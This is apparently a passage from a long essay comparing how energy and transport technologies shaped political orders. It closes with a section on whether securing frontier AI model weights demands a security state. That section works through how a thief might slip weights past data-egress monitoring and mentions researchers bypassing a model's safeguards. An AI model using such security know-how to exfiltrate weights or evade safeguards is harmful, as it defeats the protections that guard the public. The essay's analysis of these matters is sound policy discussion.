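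Some of that silicon comes from Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. *In Broad Daylight* (2021), by Laura Murphy and Nyrola Elimä of Sheffield Hallam University, reported that the region made about 45 percent of the world's solar-grade silicon. Using company records and Chinese state media, Murphy and Elimä found that producers or their suppliers had taken workers from state labor programs, in which people who refuse a placement risk detention. China's government denies that the work is forced. Since June 2022 the United States has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labor and blocked them unless the importer can prove otherwise.

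Making solar panels does not require forced labor, since factories in Germany and the United States also make solar-grade silicon. But a household that wants a cheap panel may support coercion elsewhere without knowing it. Winner's distinction between internal and external conditions helps here. The solar advocates focused on the society that uses the panels and paid little attention to the people who make them.

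Concentrated panel manufacturing makes users less vulnerable than oil imports do, because a panel keeps working for decades after its maker stops exporting. The inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid, are more worrying. Manufacturers can often control them over the internet, so one manufacturer could control thousands of small, locally owned systems. In May 2025 Lithuania began to bar Chinese companies from remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations.

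### Coal miners and the power to stop the supply

Timothy Mitchell, a British political theorist at Columbia University, gave a very different account of energy and democracy in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). He argued that coal helped bring about mass democracy in industrial countries from the 1880s because workers at a few junctions could cut off a country's energy. Miners dug coal from particular seams, and railwaymen and dockers moved it along fixed routes to power stations and factories. In his account, workers used this power, and governments' fear of it, to win the vote, legal unions, and insurance against sickness and old age.

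Mitchell also pointed out that miners spent the day in small groups underground, away from managers, and were used to making their own decisions. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries overall. Oil needs fewer workers than coal, and they stay on the surface under supervision. It also moves through pipelines and on tankers that can change course to avoid a strike. Mitchell argued that American planners after the Second World War encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil partly to weaken the miners.

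Lovins and Mitchell agree that a few people can shut down a centralized energy system. Lovins worried that "a few discontented people" could turn off a country and that the government would respond with repression, but Mitchell thinks the same weakness forced governments to make concessions. If he is right, a system that nobody can interrupt may be safer but leave ordinary people with less political power.

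Several cases support him. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium, in which miners were prominent, pushed parliament to give the vote to all adult men, though richer and better-educated men received extra votes. In 1980 striking miners in Silesia helped win Polish workers the right to form independent unions. But governments sometimes defeated such strikes. Another Belgian general strike for equal votes failed in 1902, after soldiers killed some of the strikers. Britain's government prepared for the miners' strike of 1984 by stockpiling coal at power stations and burning more oil, and after a year the miners went back to work without an agreement.

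Coal was also not necessary for democracy. Denmark mined almost none, yet it established parliamentary government in 1901 under pressure from a farmers' party. Its farmers ran a dense network of cooperative dairies at the time. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when farming dominated its economy. Mitchell's account better describes one route to democracy in industrial countries than a general rule, because it depends on workers who could organize and on governments that could not quickly find another source of energy.

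His approach does identify something the solar advocates missed. Once installed, a solar panel needs no fuel and very little labor, so workers can't cut off its power by going on strike. Owners can reduce their dependence on a utility, as Pakistanis did, but that gives them no leverage over the government. The workers everyone now depends on are those who make the panels, and Chinese law does not allow them to form independent unions.

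## Comparing political systems that use the same technology

The natural way to test whether a technology requires a particular political order is to compare how people organize the work around it under different political systems. Solar panels, for example, could be compared across Berlin, Dubai and Lahore, where they work the same way under governments that have little in common. Historians have made such comparisons for railroads and electricity, and social scientists have studied which kinds of state build nuclear reactors.

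If democracies and dictatorships come to organize the same technology alike, the technology may be the reason, but the similarity could also have other causes. Differences in how they organize it are stronger evidence, because the technology can require at most the features that both systems still share.

| Other cause of convergence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | One country copies another's methods, or hires its engineers | In 1842 Tsar Nicholas I hired George Whistler, formerly of the Western Railroad, to help build the line from Saint Petersburg to Moscow |
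| A common supplier | The seller provides the manuals and training along with the equipment | The Soviet Union built reactors across Eastern Europe |
| Selection | Only states that already have the order adopt the technology | Governments that want bombs tend to have strong security services before they have plutonium |

In 1889, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor had compared the marriage customs of some 350 societies, the English statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since neighboring peoples might have borrowed customs from one another. Similarly, ten countries that copied the same railroad are closer to one observation than to ten.

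The result of a comparison also depends on how closely one looks. Every railway has somebody who decides which train goes first, so at that level all countries look the same. The politically interesting differences are in who owns the railway, who can dismiss the person in charge, and whether anyone outside can object.

### The thesis that industry makes societies alike

The American labor economists Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers made an especially broad claim of convergence in *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960). They accepted that countries start out differently, depending on whether a dynasty, a middle class, revolutionaries, colonial administrators or nationalists lead industrialization. But they thought that industry everywhere then needs educated workers who can move between jobs, large organizations with managers and managed, and extensive rules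 about work. They expected all industrial countries to move toward "pluralistic industrialism", in which the state, companies and occupational associations share power and none dominates.

Kerr and his colleagues thought advanced industry would eventually wear down authoritarian control, because a government can force peasants to dig a canal, but it needs engineers and managers to use their own judgment, and such people expect a say in decisions. This is almost the reverse of Hayes's argument.

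The British sociologist John Goldthorpe answered them in a 1964 essay on social stratification. He doubted that industrial societies were becoming alike even in how they distributed income and status, and his main evidence was the Soviet Union. In the early 1930s Stalin attacked equal pay and widened the gaps between skilled and unskilled workers, and from the mid-1950s his successors narrowed them again. In the West, pay depended much more on markets and bargaining. Goldthorpe concluded that even where two countries' pay scales looked similar, one was the result of a political decision, and another such decision could reverse it.

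His objection improves the test, because two countries can look alike at one moment for different reasons. It doesn't show that rulers can run an industrial country however they like, since Stalin presumably widened pay gaps partly because factories were short of skilled workers. Kerr himself moderated his claim in *The Future of Industrial Societies* (1983), where he still saw convergence in how people worked and lived, but much less in political structures and beliefs. Later evidence is mixed. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but China now makes more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods under a one-party state.

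### Railroads in the United States and Prussia

A study of a single technology is easier to check than a theory of industrial society. Dunlavy's *Politics and Industrialization* (1994) compares early railroads in the United States, where voters elected the governments and the states held much of the power, and in Prussia, a monarchy with a central bureaucracy. Dunlavy found that the American states directed their railroads more than the Prussian state did, the opposite of what one might expect. The table also draws on her earlier article, *Mirror Images* (1991).

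| | United States | Prussia |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy before 1848 | States funded and regulated railroads energetically | The crown largely left them to private companies |
| Track in 1850 | More than 14,000 km | 3,000 km |
| Track per 10,000 people | 6 km | 1.8 km |
| Construction | Fast, cheap and varied | Careful, expensive and standardized |
| National cooperation between companies | Early attempts failed | Companies and engineers organized easily |

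The structure of each government explains much of this. American states competed with one another for trade, so each had a reason to pay for lines. The Prussian crown held back because subsidies would have meant asking assemblies for money and giving up some power in return. Prussian companies faced one central government, which gave them a reason to form a national association, whereas American companies faced different laws in every state. Schwantes's *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* describes how American railroads still had markedly different operating practices after the Civil War, because no national body set common ones. Companies within one country therefore did the same dangerous job under different rules.

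Dunlavy thought that the two countries later converged, so that their industrial capitalism and government differed "in degree, not in kind". A railroad must pay for its track and its loans whether its trains are full or empty, so managers try to spread these fixed costs over more traffic by building or buying larger systems. By the late nineteenth century, both countries had huge railroads run by managerial hierarchies of the kind Chandler described, and railroad politics had become national.

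*Politics and Industrialization* (1995), a review of her book in the journal *Technology and Culture*, called this conclusion premature. The conclusion came mostly from a long epilogue, and the reviewer's own research suggested that disputed rules of corporation law had shaped American railroads' costs as much as the technology had. The argument for convergence rests on those costs, so if the law helped determine how heavy they were, politics was still influencing the outcome when technology had supposedly taken over.

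Railroad ownership did not converge either. By the 1870s the state owned roughly half of Prussia's railroad mileage, and Bismarck then persuaded the Prussian parliament to let the state buy the major private lines. American lines stayed private. The Prussian state railways also refused to employ Social Democrats, a political restriction that running trains did not require. This evidence fits Chandler's claim about hierarchy within companies reasonably well, but it gives little support to extending that claim to the state.

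Railroads even helped to weaken Prussia's authoritarian government. Under a law of 1820, the crown could not take on large new debts without the consent of a national assembly, and the kings avoided calling one for a quarter of a century. In 1847 Friedrich Wilhelm IV wanted a loan for a railway to East Prussia, so he brought the provincial assemblies together in Berlin. They refused the loan, and revolution followed in March 1848. Dunlavy argues that the unprecedented sums railroads needed helped to change Prussia's political structure. Bad harvests and the revolution in Paris were also important.

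### Railway policy in three countries

Dobbin's *Forging Industrial Policy* (1994) found lasting differences in how governments promoted industry. By 1900 the United States, Britain and France had very different strategies, and each resembled the country's way of keeping political order. In the United States, where self-governing communities were the basis of politics, state and local governments first paid for railways themselves, then turned to enforcing competition after speculators and corrupt directors stole public money. In France, where the monarchy had built the state by subduing the nobility, officials distrusted private power and planned the rail network centrally. Britain, which had long protected the independence of local elites, tried to protect individual firms.

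Dobbin argues that political culture limited which solutions people could imagine. He does not claim that it fixed every policy in advance, since Americans abandoned their first approach. In the opening chapter of *Forging Industrial Policy*, he blames the neglect of such traditions on a modern belief that logic and reason will eventually eliminate them. Kerr and his colleagues expected something similar.

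His findings count against technological determinism, but they also fit poorly with the view that the type of regime determines railway policy. French planning outlasted a constitutional monarchy, an empire and several republics. In France at least, administrative habits predict railway policy better than whether the country was a democracy at the time.

Millward (1995), an economic historian, admired the book but found the British case hard to follow. Cartels hurt the entrepreneurs they exclude, and laws against mergers stop firms from growing, so it is unclear how both can express a policy of protecting entrepreneurs. Britain also nationalized much of its industry in the twentieth century, which looks like a change of policy rather than a continuation of the old one. He also doubted that corruption could explain so much of the American turn to competition. With only three countries, it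 is easy to fit an explanation based on national tradition after the fact, so the book is better evidence that policies differed than of why they differed.

### Electricity in Berlin, Chicago and London

Political influence is harder to show in electric power than in railways, because large power stations had clear economic advantages by the early twentieth century. In *Networks of power*, the American historian Hughes compared electric power in Berlin, Chicago and London between 1880 and 1930. His chapter titles summarize his conclusions: "The Coordination of Technology and Politics" for Berlin, "The Dominance of Technology" for Chicago, and "The Primacy of Politics" for London.

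In Chicago, Samuel Insull bought up rival companies and served the city from a few very large stations. He cut prices to win ordinary households, which kept his generators in use for more of the day. In Berlin, one private company supplied the city under a contract that gave the city government a share of its income. The company concentrated on factories and trams. Greater London, just before the First World War, had 65 electricity suppliers and ten different frequencies. Parliament had given local authorities the right to buy out private suppliers, and the boroughs guarded their independence. A 1905 proposal for a company to supply the whole area from large stations failed in Parliament.

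All three cities had access to the same machines. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), differences in jurisdiction, local autonomy and cultural attitudes shaped their systems even after engineers had settled the basic technology. Tulane Law School's *What's Old Is New Again* stresses that Berlin had a better electricity supply than London, which reverses the usual contrast between a democratic, advanced London and an autocratic, backward Berlin. Berlin's government was elected, but richer taxpayers' votes carried more weight.

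Yet autocracy can't explain Berlin's success, because Chicago was more democratic and had the most centralized electricity supply of the three cities. London and Chicago both had elected governments, but London's supply was the least centralized because more local bodies there could block a large supplier.

Spinuzzi (2004) objected on his blog that Hughes was wrong to separate technology from politics by treating technology as dominant in Chicago and politics as dominant in London. Insull's career supports the objection. He needed the city's permission to lay cables, and he campaigned for state regulation, which protected his monopoly. Technology may seem to have dominated in Chicago only because the city's politics suited large stations. Hughes's comparison still shows that the same equipment can work under very different arrangements, though not equally well. Fragmentation left London with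 small, expensive stations. Even after Parliament created the national grid in 1926, hundreds of local suppliers, many of them municipal, kept selling the electricity until 1948.

### Reactors in the Soviet Union and the West

Civil reactors allow a sharper comparison, because the Soviet Union and the Western democracies ran them at the same time. Plant jobs were much alike in both. A shift supervisor directed reactor and turbine operators, who followed written limits, and a distant dispatcher told the plant how much power the grid needed. Some of this similarity probably comes from the physics and some from ordinary power stations, which both sides had run for decades. Sonja Schmid, a historian of technology, describes in *Producing Power* (2015) how the Soviet government moved its nuclear plants in the 1960s from the secretive ministry that made weapons to the ordinary electricity ministry,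 many of whose staff had trained on coal.

Both systems also failed to make operators understand dangers that the designers knew about. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced a stuck valve and cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island did eighteen months later. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had warned that this could happen again, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the reactor exploded in April 1986 after the operators pressed the button to shut it down. Tests at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 had shown that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of cutting it. The designers knew this, but the operators did not understand the danger.

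The larger differences appeared outside the control room. A presidential commission published a critical report on Three Mile Island within seven months of the accident. The Soviet government put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators and sent the plant's director to a labor camp. Soviet investigators did not officially acknowledge how much the reactor's design had contributed until 1991, the year the state collapsed. Western reactors also normally had a containment, a strong sealed building meant to hold in radioactive gas, and Chernobyl had nothing comparable. But Western regulation was not always independent, since the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975.

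Finland and East Germany had different political systems but bought reactors from the same supplier. Finland bought Soviet pressurized water reactors for its plant at Loviisa, which began supplying power in 1977, but it insisted on a containment and on Western safety and control equipment. East Germany bought reactors of the same family for Greifswald and ran them without a full containment. After reunification, the German authorities closed them as unsafe, while Loviisa still operates. The models were not identical, and Finland could pay for Western equipment more easily. Even so, Finland, which had a free press and elections, gave its public more protection.

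### Which states build reactors

If nuclear power suits authoritarian government, authoritarian states might be quicker to adopt it. *Democratic quality and nuclear power* (Neumann, Sorge and colleagues, 2020) studied 166 countries from 1960 to 2017 and found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce it. It also found that countries with nuclear warheads were more likely to keep using nuclear power.

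*Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020), a related analysis by some of the same researchers, sorted 177 countries by their status in 2017 into those with reactors, "potential newcomers", and those without nuclear plans. It measured freedom on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient for newcomers was −2.51, which means that moving from the least free to the most free end of the scale divided a country's odds of being a newcomer, rather than having no nuclear plans, by about 12. But a country counted as a newcomer if it had signed at least one agreement on nuclear cooperation. Uganda and Ecuador qualified, and only 4 of the 37 newcomers were building anything, so the result is better evidence about which countries sign agreements than about which build reactors. For the 31 countries that already had reactors, the coefficient was positive (2.67) but too uncertain to distinguish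 from zero.

Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Failing the formative phase*. They studied 79 countries that had shown interest in nuclear power and had an electricity system large enough for a reactor. For each year from 1950 to 2018, they estimated the odds that a country would connect its first sizable commercial reactor to the grid.

| Change in a country's situation | Odds of connecting a first reactor that year |
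|---|---|
| Electricity demand growing by more than 2 terawatt-hours a year | About 13 times higher |
| More than a quarter of the fuel for electricity imported | About 3 times higher |
| Economy one standard deviation larger | About 2.3 times higher |
| Foreign policy one standard deviation closer to that of the United States | About 1.5 times higher |
| Electricity market one standard deviation more open to competition | Less than half as high |
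| One standard deviation more democratic | About 3 percent lower |

The democracy coefficient was −0.030 with a standard error of 0.272. The true effect could plausibly range from 43 percent lower odds to 65 percent higher odds, so the study doesn't prove that democracy is irrelevant. When Brutschin and colleagues looked at the start of construction instead, the coefficient was −0.327, or about 28 percent lower odds. The direction of this result fits Neumann's argument, but it could be due to chance.

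The two studies disagree partly because they use different samples and definitions of adoption. Brutschin and colleagues also think Neumann and colleagues left out two influences. The first is membership of COMECON, the Soviet-led economic bloc, whose East European members were dictatorships and got reactors because Moscow supplied them. The second is timing. Most of the rich countries that wanted reactors had them by the 1980s, just as democracy was spreading. From then on there were more democracies and fewer new adopters, which would make it look as if democracies avoided nuclear power even if neither trend caused the other.

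This explanation is plausible, but Brutschin and colleagues did not test it fully, since none of their reported models includes both democracy and COMECON membership. The dates they list allow a simpler check. The next table groups the 34 countries in their study that had built a sizable reactor or were building their first, by the year construction began and by whether the government faced competitive national elections at the time.

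| Construction began | Democracies | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1969 | 11 | 4 |
| 1970–1979 | 2 | 10 |
| 1980–2018 | 1 | 6 |

Some of the classifications are debatable. Switzerland counts as a democracy although women could not yet vote there, and apartheid South Africa does not. Reclassifying these countries does not change the pattern. Early adopters were mostly democracies, including Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, and Finland followed in 1971. Once they had reactors, the countries left to adopt were on average poorer and less democratic. Findings about which countries introduce nuclear power will therefore differ depending on the decade studied.

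Other research is just as divided. Brutschin and colleagues cite one study that found democracy had no effect on whether countries start building, another that found democracies build faster, and a third that found autocracies build faster. *Democracy and Electricity* compares each of 131 countries with itself from 1990 to 2018. Nuclear output tended to grow faster when a country became more democratic, but the result was only just statistically significant and the effect varied greatly between countries. Nearly all nuclear countries had built their first reactors before 1990, so this is evidence about expanding or running plants, not about adopting nuclear power.

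Countries that recently began building their first nuclear plants fit the claim that authoritarian states are now keener to buy reactors. Of the four doing so in 2020, the United Arab Emirates and Belarus have finished, while Turkey and Bangladesh were still building in 2025. Egypt began construction in 2022. None of the five was a secure democracy when it started. Russia is the supplier to all of them except the Emirates, and it agreed to lend Belarus and Bangladesh 90 percent of the cost. Cheap Russian loans may explain these choices just as well as the buyers' politics. The Emirates bought from South Korea, a democracy, and Poland plans to build its first plant with an American company. Among countries with existing reactors, China was responsible for about half of the world's construction in 2025, but Britain, India and South Korea were building too.

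The market result in Brutschin's study suggests a narrower compatibility claim. A reactor costs billions and takes decades to pay back, so it suits a state that can promise a price for the electricity or carry the financial risk itself. Authoritarian governments can do this, but so could France, a democracy. Democracies do have more ways to reject a reactor. In 1978, Austrians voted 50.5 to 49.5 percent against starting a completed reactor at Zwentendorf.

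### Choosing reactors and becoming authoritarian

Hayes's claim was about the effect of nuclear power on politics, so the relevant evidence is what happened to countries after they adopted it. Adoption statistics concern how a country's politics affects its choice of technology. Even if every future buyer were a dictatorship, that would not support Hayes, because the buyers would have been dictatorships beforehand.

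Twenty of the 34 countries had no competitive elections when they began their first sizable reactor. Thirteen of those twenty later became democracies or, like East Germany, joined one, and most had a reactor running at the time. The thirteen include Spain, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, South Africa, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Among the fourteen countries that began as democracies, India suspended civil liberties from 1975 to 1977 and Pakistan's army seized power in 1999, but reactors played no evident part in either event. Democracy also spread among countries without reactors in these decades, so the count doesn't rule out that nuclear power slowed it slightly in some places, but it does show that a reactor program is no great obstacle to ending a dictatorship.

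Authoritarian rule has sometimes been an obstacle to nuclear power. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Jessica Lovering, a researcher who supports nuclear power, describes two cases. Ferdinand Marcos pushed through the Bataan plant in the Philippines in the 1970s while suppressing dissent, and many Filipinos came to associate the plant with corruption. He fell in February 1986, and the new government mothballed the plant two months later, just after Chernobyl. It has never operated. In Taiwan, the ruling Kuomintang expanded nuclear power under authoritarian rule, and opposition to reactors became part of the movement for democracy. The Democratic Progressive Party, which grew out of that movement, closed the last reactor in 2025, though there is now an effort to restart some reactors.

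South Korea had a similar start. Park Chung-hee's government began building the first reactor in 1972, the year he declared martial law and gave himself almost unlimited power. After the country democratized in 1987, it kept building reactors, which now supply about a third of its electricity. Taiwan and South Korea both adopted nuclear power under authoritarian governments and moved to free elections within a few years of each other, but their voters and governments made opposite decisions about it.

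## Whether securing frontier AI would demand a security state

Countries have had seventy years to organize nuclear power in different ways. Frontier AI is only a few years old, and a handful of companies in the United States and China make the strongest models, so claims about the political order it requires are still forecasts, as Ayres's were in 1975. The closest successor to his argument puts model weights in the place of plutonium:

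1. Thieves can steal the weights of a frontier model.
2. A stolen model could do great harm.
3. Only the secrecy and vetting that states use for weapons can stop a determined foreign government from stealing it.
4. Governments will therefore impose security rule on the laboratories, and then on AI research at large, because the knowledge behind a model is as valuable as its weights.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. The second has become much easier to defend since then. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's models helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, though not in any system in use. A later model, Mythos 5, finds and exploits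 software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests, but a thief who copied the weights would have the model without the classifiers.

### Five levels of security

The third premise depends on who the thief is. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

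| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
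| 5 | A leading state agency that makes the theft a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report by Nevo and colleagues covers 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive coauthored the report. Nevo and colleagues advised companies to keep model weights on a few tightly controlled systems and to give fewer people access to them. They thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

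Laboratories have since moved up the scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than a hundred security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data, but it did not claim that they would stop an attack by a state. Practice remained uneven, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. In May 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out the first version of a standard for level 5, designed for data centers that also have to stay productive.

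The levels help to answer how safe is safe enough, a question that writers on plutonium left open. Terrorists who wanted a model for mass murder would mostly be level 3 attackers at best, and a laboratory could stop them without an intelligence agency's help. Only a state can mount a level 5 operation. The states best able to do so have their own AI laboratories or can use models that trail the best by months, and they risk losing their own cities if they misuse what they steal. The strictest security would therefore guard against thieves who are less likely than terrorists to cause a massacre. Anyone who wants level 5 security has to argue that losing a lead over a rival government would itself be a catastrophe, or that the rival would let the model spread.

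### Three arguments for tighter control

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that losing the lead in AI would be a catastrophe. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly, so that a lead of months could become decisive military superiority. A theft just before that point could erase the lead. He thought no startup could resist a state intelligence service. He wanted isolated data centers, secure rooms, clearances, constant monitoring of staff and limits on their freedom to leave. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, through something like the Manhattan Project.

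His best historical evidence concerns basic research. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, since another German physicist had noticed the impurities. The case suggests that withholding a single measurement can matter. But the physicists arranged this secrecy themselves, through a committee that reviewed papers before publication, without requiring security clearances. The Manhattan Project's far stricter secrecy and vetting did not stop Klaus Fuchs from giving the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

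Aschenbrenner's regime would apply to people who work in laboratories, so his claim is about internal conditions. He did not think the country would have to give up its freedoms, and he trusted American checks and balances to restrain a government project better than a private company's board could restrain its chief executive.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend securing model weights, tracking AI chips and screening users to guard against terrorists, but they rely mainly on deterrence against rival states. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and in the extreme case by attacking the data centers. Deterrence works better when each side can see what the other is building, so they recommend "transparency into datacenters".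 They also want to make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. If deterrence works, it replaces some of the secrecy that Aschenbrenner thought indispensable, but it would also give intelligence agencies a large new task abroad, and a mistaken act of sabotage could start a war.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the argument that would extend control furthest into society. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could destroy a city with household materials, and one person in a million wanted to, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Even if police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 cities would be destroyed, so prevention would have to be nearly total. Bostrom described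 one way to achieve this, a "freedom tag" that everybody would wear, with cameras and microphones that computers monitor around the clock.

Bostrom did not claim that the urn holds such a ball, and he acknowledged that the same surveillance could make a tyranny permanent. For AI, his argument applies once the security Aschenbrenner proposes has failed, or once somebody has published an equally strong model. If a model that anyone could run on a home computer could kill millions, guarding laboratories would no longer help, and governments would have to watch everybody with a computer. That conclusion also assumes there is no defense against what the model does. The present world has more defenses than the one Bostrom imagined, because software companies can repair flaws and firms that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences.

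### Weights compared with plutonium

Hendrycks and colleagues liken AI chips to uranium, and others have compared model weights to plutonium. The plutonium comparison is less exact, and the differences between weights and plutonium affect which parts of Ayres's argument apply to AI.

| | Separated plutonium | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What theft removes | The material, so the accounts come up short | Nothing; the owner still has the original |
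| How guards might notice | Weighing and radiation detectors | Access logs and monitoring of outgoing data |
| Amount a thief needs | 4 to 9 kilograms, a tiny part of a large plant's output | Nearly the whole file |
| What else a thief needs | Explosives and skilled builders | Chips to run it |
| Recovery after a loss | Possible until someone uses it | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| How long it stays dangerous | Tens of thousands of years | Until similar models are freely available, perhaps months |
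| People with access | At most 20,000 cleared workers, by a 1977 forecast for 2000 | A few for the weights, but thousands know some of the methods |

A thief needs nearly all of a model's weights, so slow theft is harder than it was in Ayres's plutonium plant, where a worker could hide enough for a bomb within 0.2 percent of a year's output. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or one terabyte in total, and the data center sends its customers two terabytes of answers a day. If the monitors overlook an unexplained 0.1 percent of that traffic, a thief could remove 2 gigabytes a day and would need 500 days, by which time the model would be out of date. If they overlook 5 percent, the thief would need 10 days. Good monitoring of the machines can therefore replace much of the investigation into employees' lives that Ayres expected. It does less against an insider who can carry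 out a portable drive, so two-person approval and a small number of authorized staff still matter.

A stolen AI model, unlike stolen plutonium, cannot be recovered once it has been copied, and this has mixed effects on civil liberties. Ayres's most frightening predictions, house-to-house searches and martial law, depended on the chance of finding stolen plutonium before it exploded. Soldiers cannot recover a model that thieves have already copied abroad. When LLaMA leaked, Meta asked websites to take down the copies, people went on sharing them, and nobody searched any homes. A worse leak might frighten a government into watching the people most likely to misuse the model, but it would have no reason to seal off a city. But prevention matters more when a loss can't be reversed, and Barton and Shattuck both thought prevention would do more lasting harm to liberty than any crisis.

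Chips may be a better point of control because they resemble nuclear material more than weights do. They are physical, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a data center large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city. Governments can control chips through export licenses, customs checks and built-in features that report a chip's location. These measures burden companies and shipments without requiring investigations of researchers' friends. But they would not stop a small group with a stolen model. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the one-terabyte model in the example. Chip controls mainly limit how many copies a thief can run and whether a rival can train something better, so they can supplement the protection of weights but not replace it.

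### What governments and companies have done

AI laboratories began vetting staff more closely before any government told them to. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were among the companies doing more to screen employees over fears of Chinese espionage. Those fears had some basis. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI computing systems for about a year before Google noticed. Prosecutors used ordinary criminal law, as the German authorities did with the plutonium thief at Karlsruhe.

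The American government became much more directly involved in 2026, when President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on June 2. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models its framework would cover. Developers could volunteer for a government review before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly ruled out licenses or permits for AI models.

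Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to impose something close to a permit requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an "unprecedented step". Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

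The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest future models for testing before release.

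Developers now often release their strongest models to a limited group first. The government approved the American organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, and another developer released models to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. In September OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and limited its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricted release protects the public from misuse, but officials and companies then decide together who may use the best tools.

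In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies. It began by telling laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but on the whole approved of it as sensible foresight.

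In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas and exempts technology that is already public, but it leaves out access through websites and apps. On that point, a one-party state proposed a narrower rule than the United States had imposed in June. Both governments chose export controls, perhaps because the technology requires them. Imitation and habit explain the similarity about as well, because the two rivals watch each other closely and already had export control laws.

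### From weights to mathematics

Model weights are stored in files, but much of what makes a model good is knowledge in people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five levels to this knowledge and finds 44 kinds of attack. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to give an insight away. The report presents the levels as a way to describe protection and does not recommend that every insight receive it. Protecting this knowledge is the most plausible route from guarding laboratories to policing research, because the obvious way to protect what people know is to control whom they talk to and what they publish.

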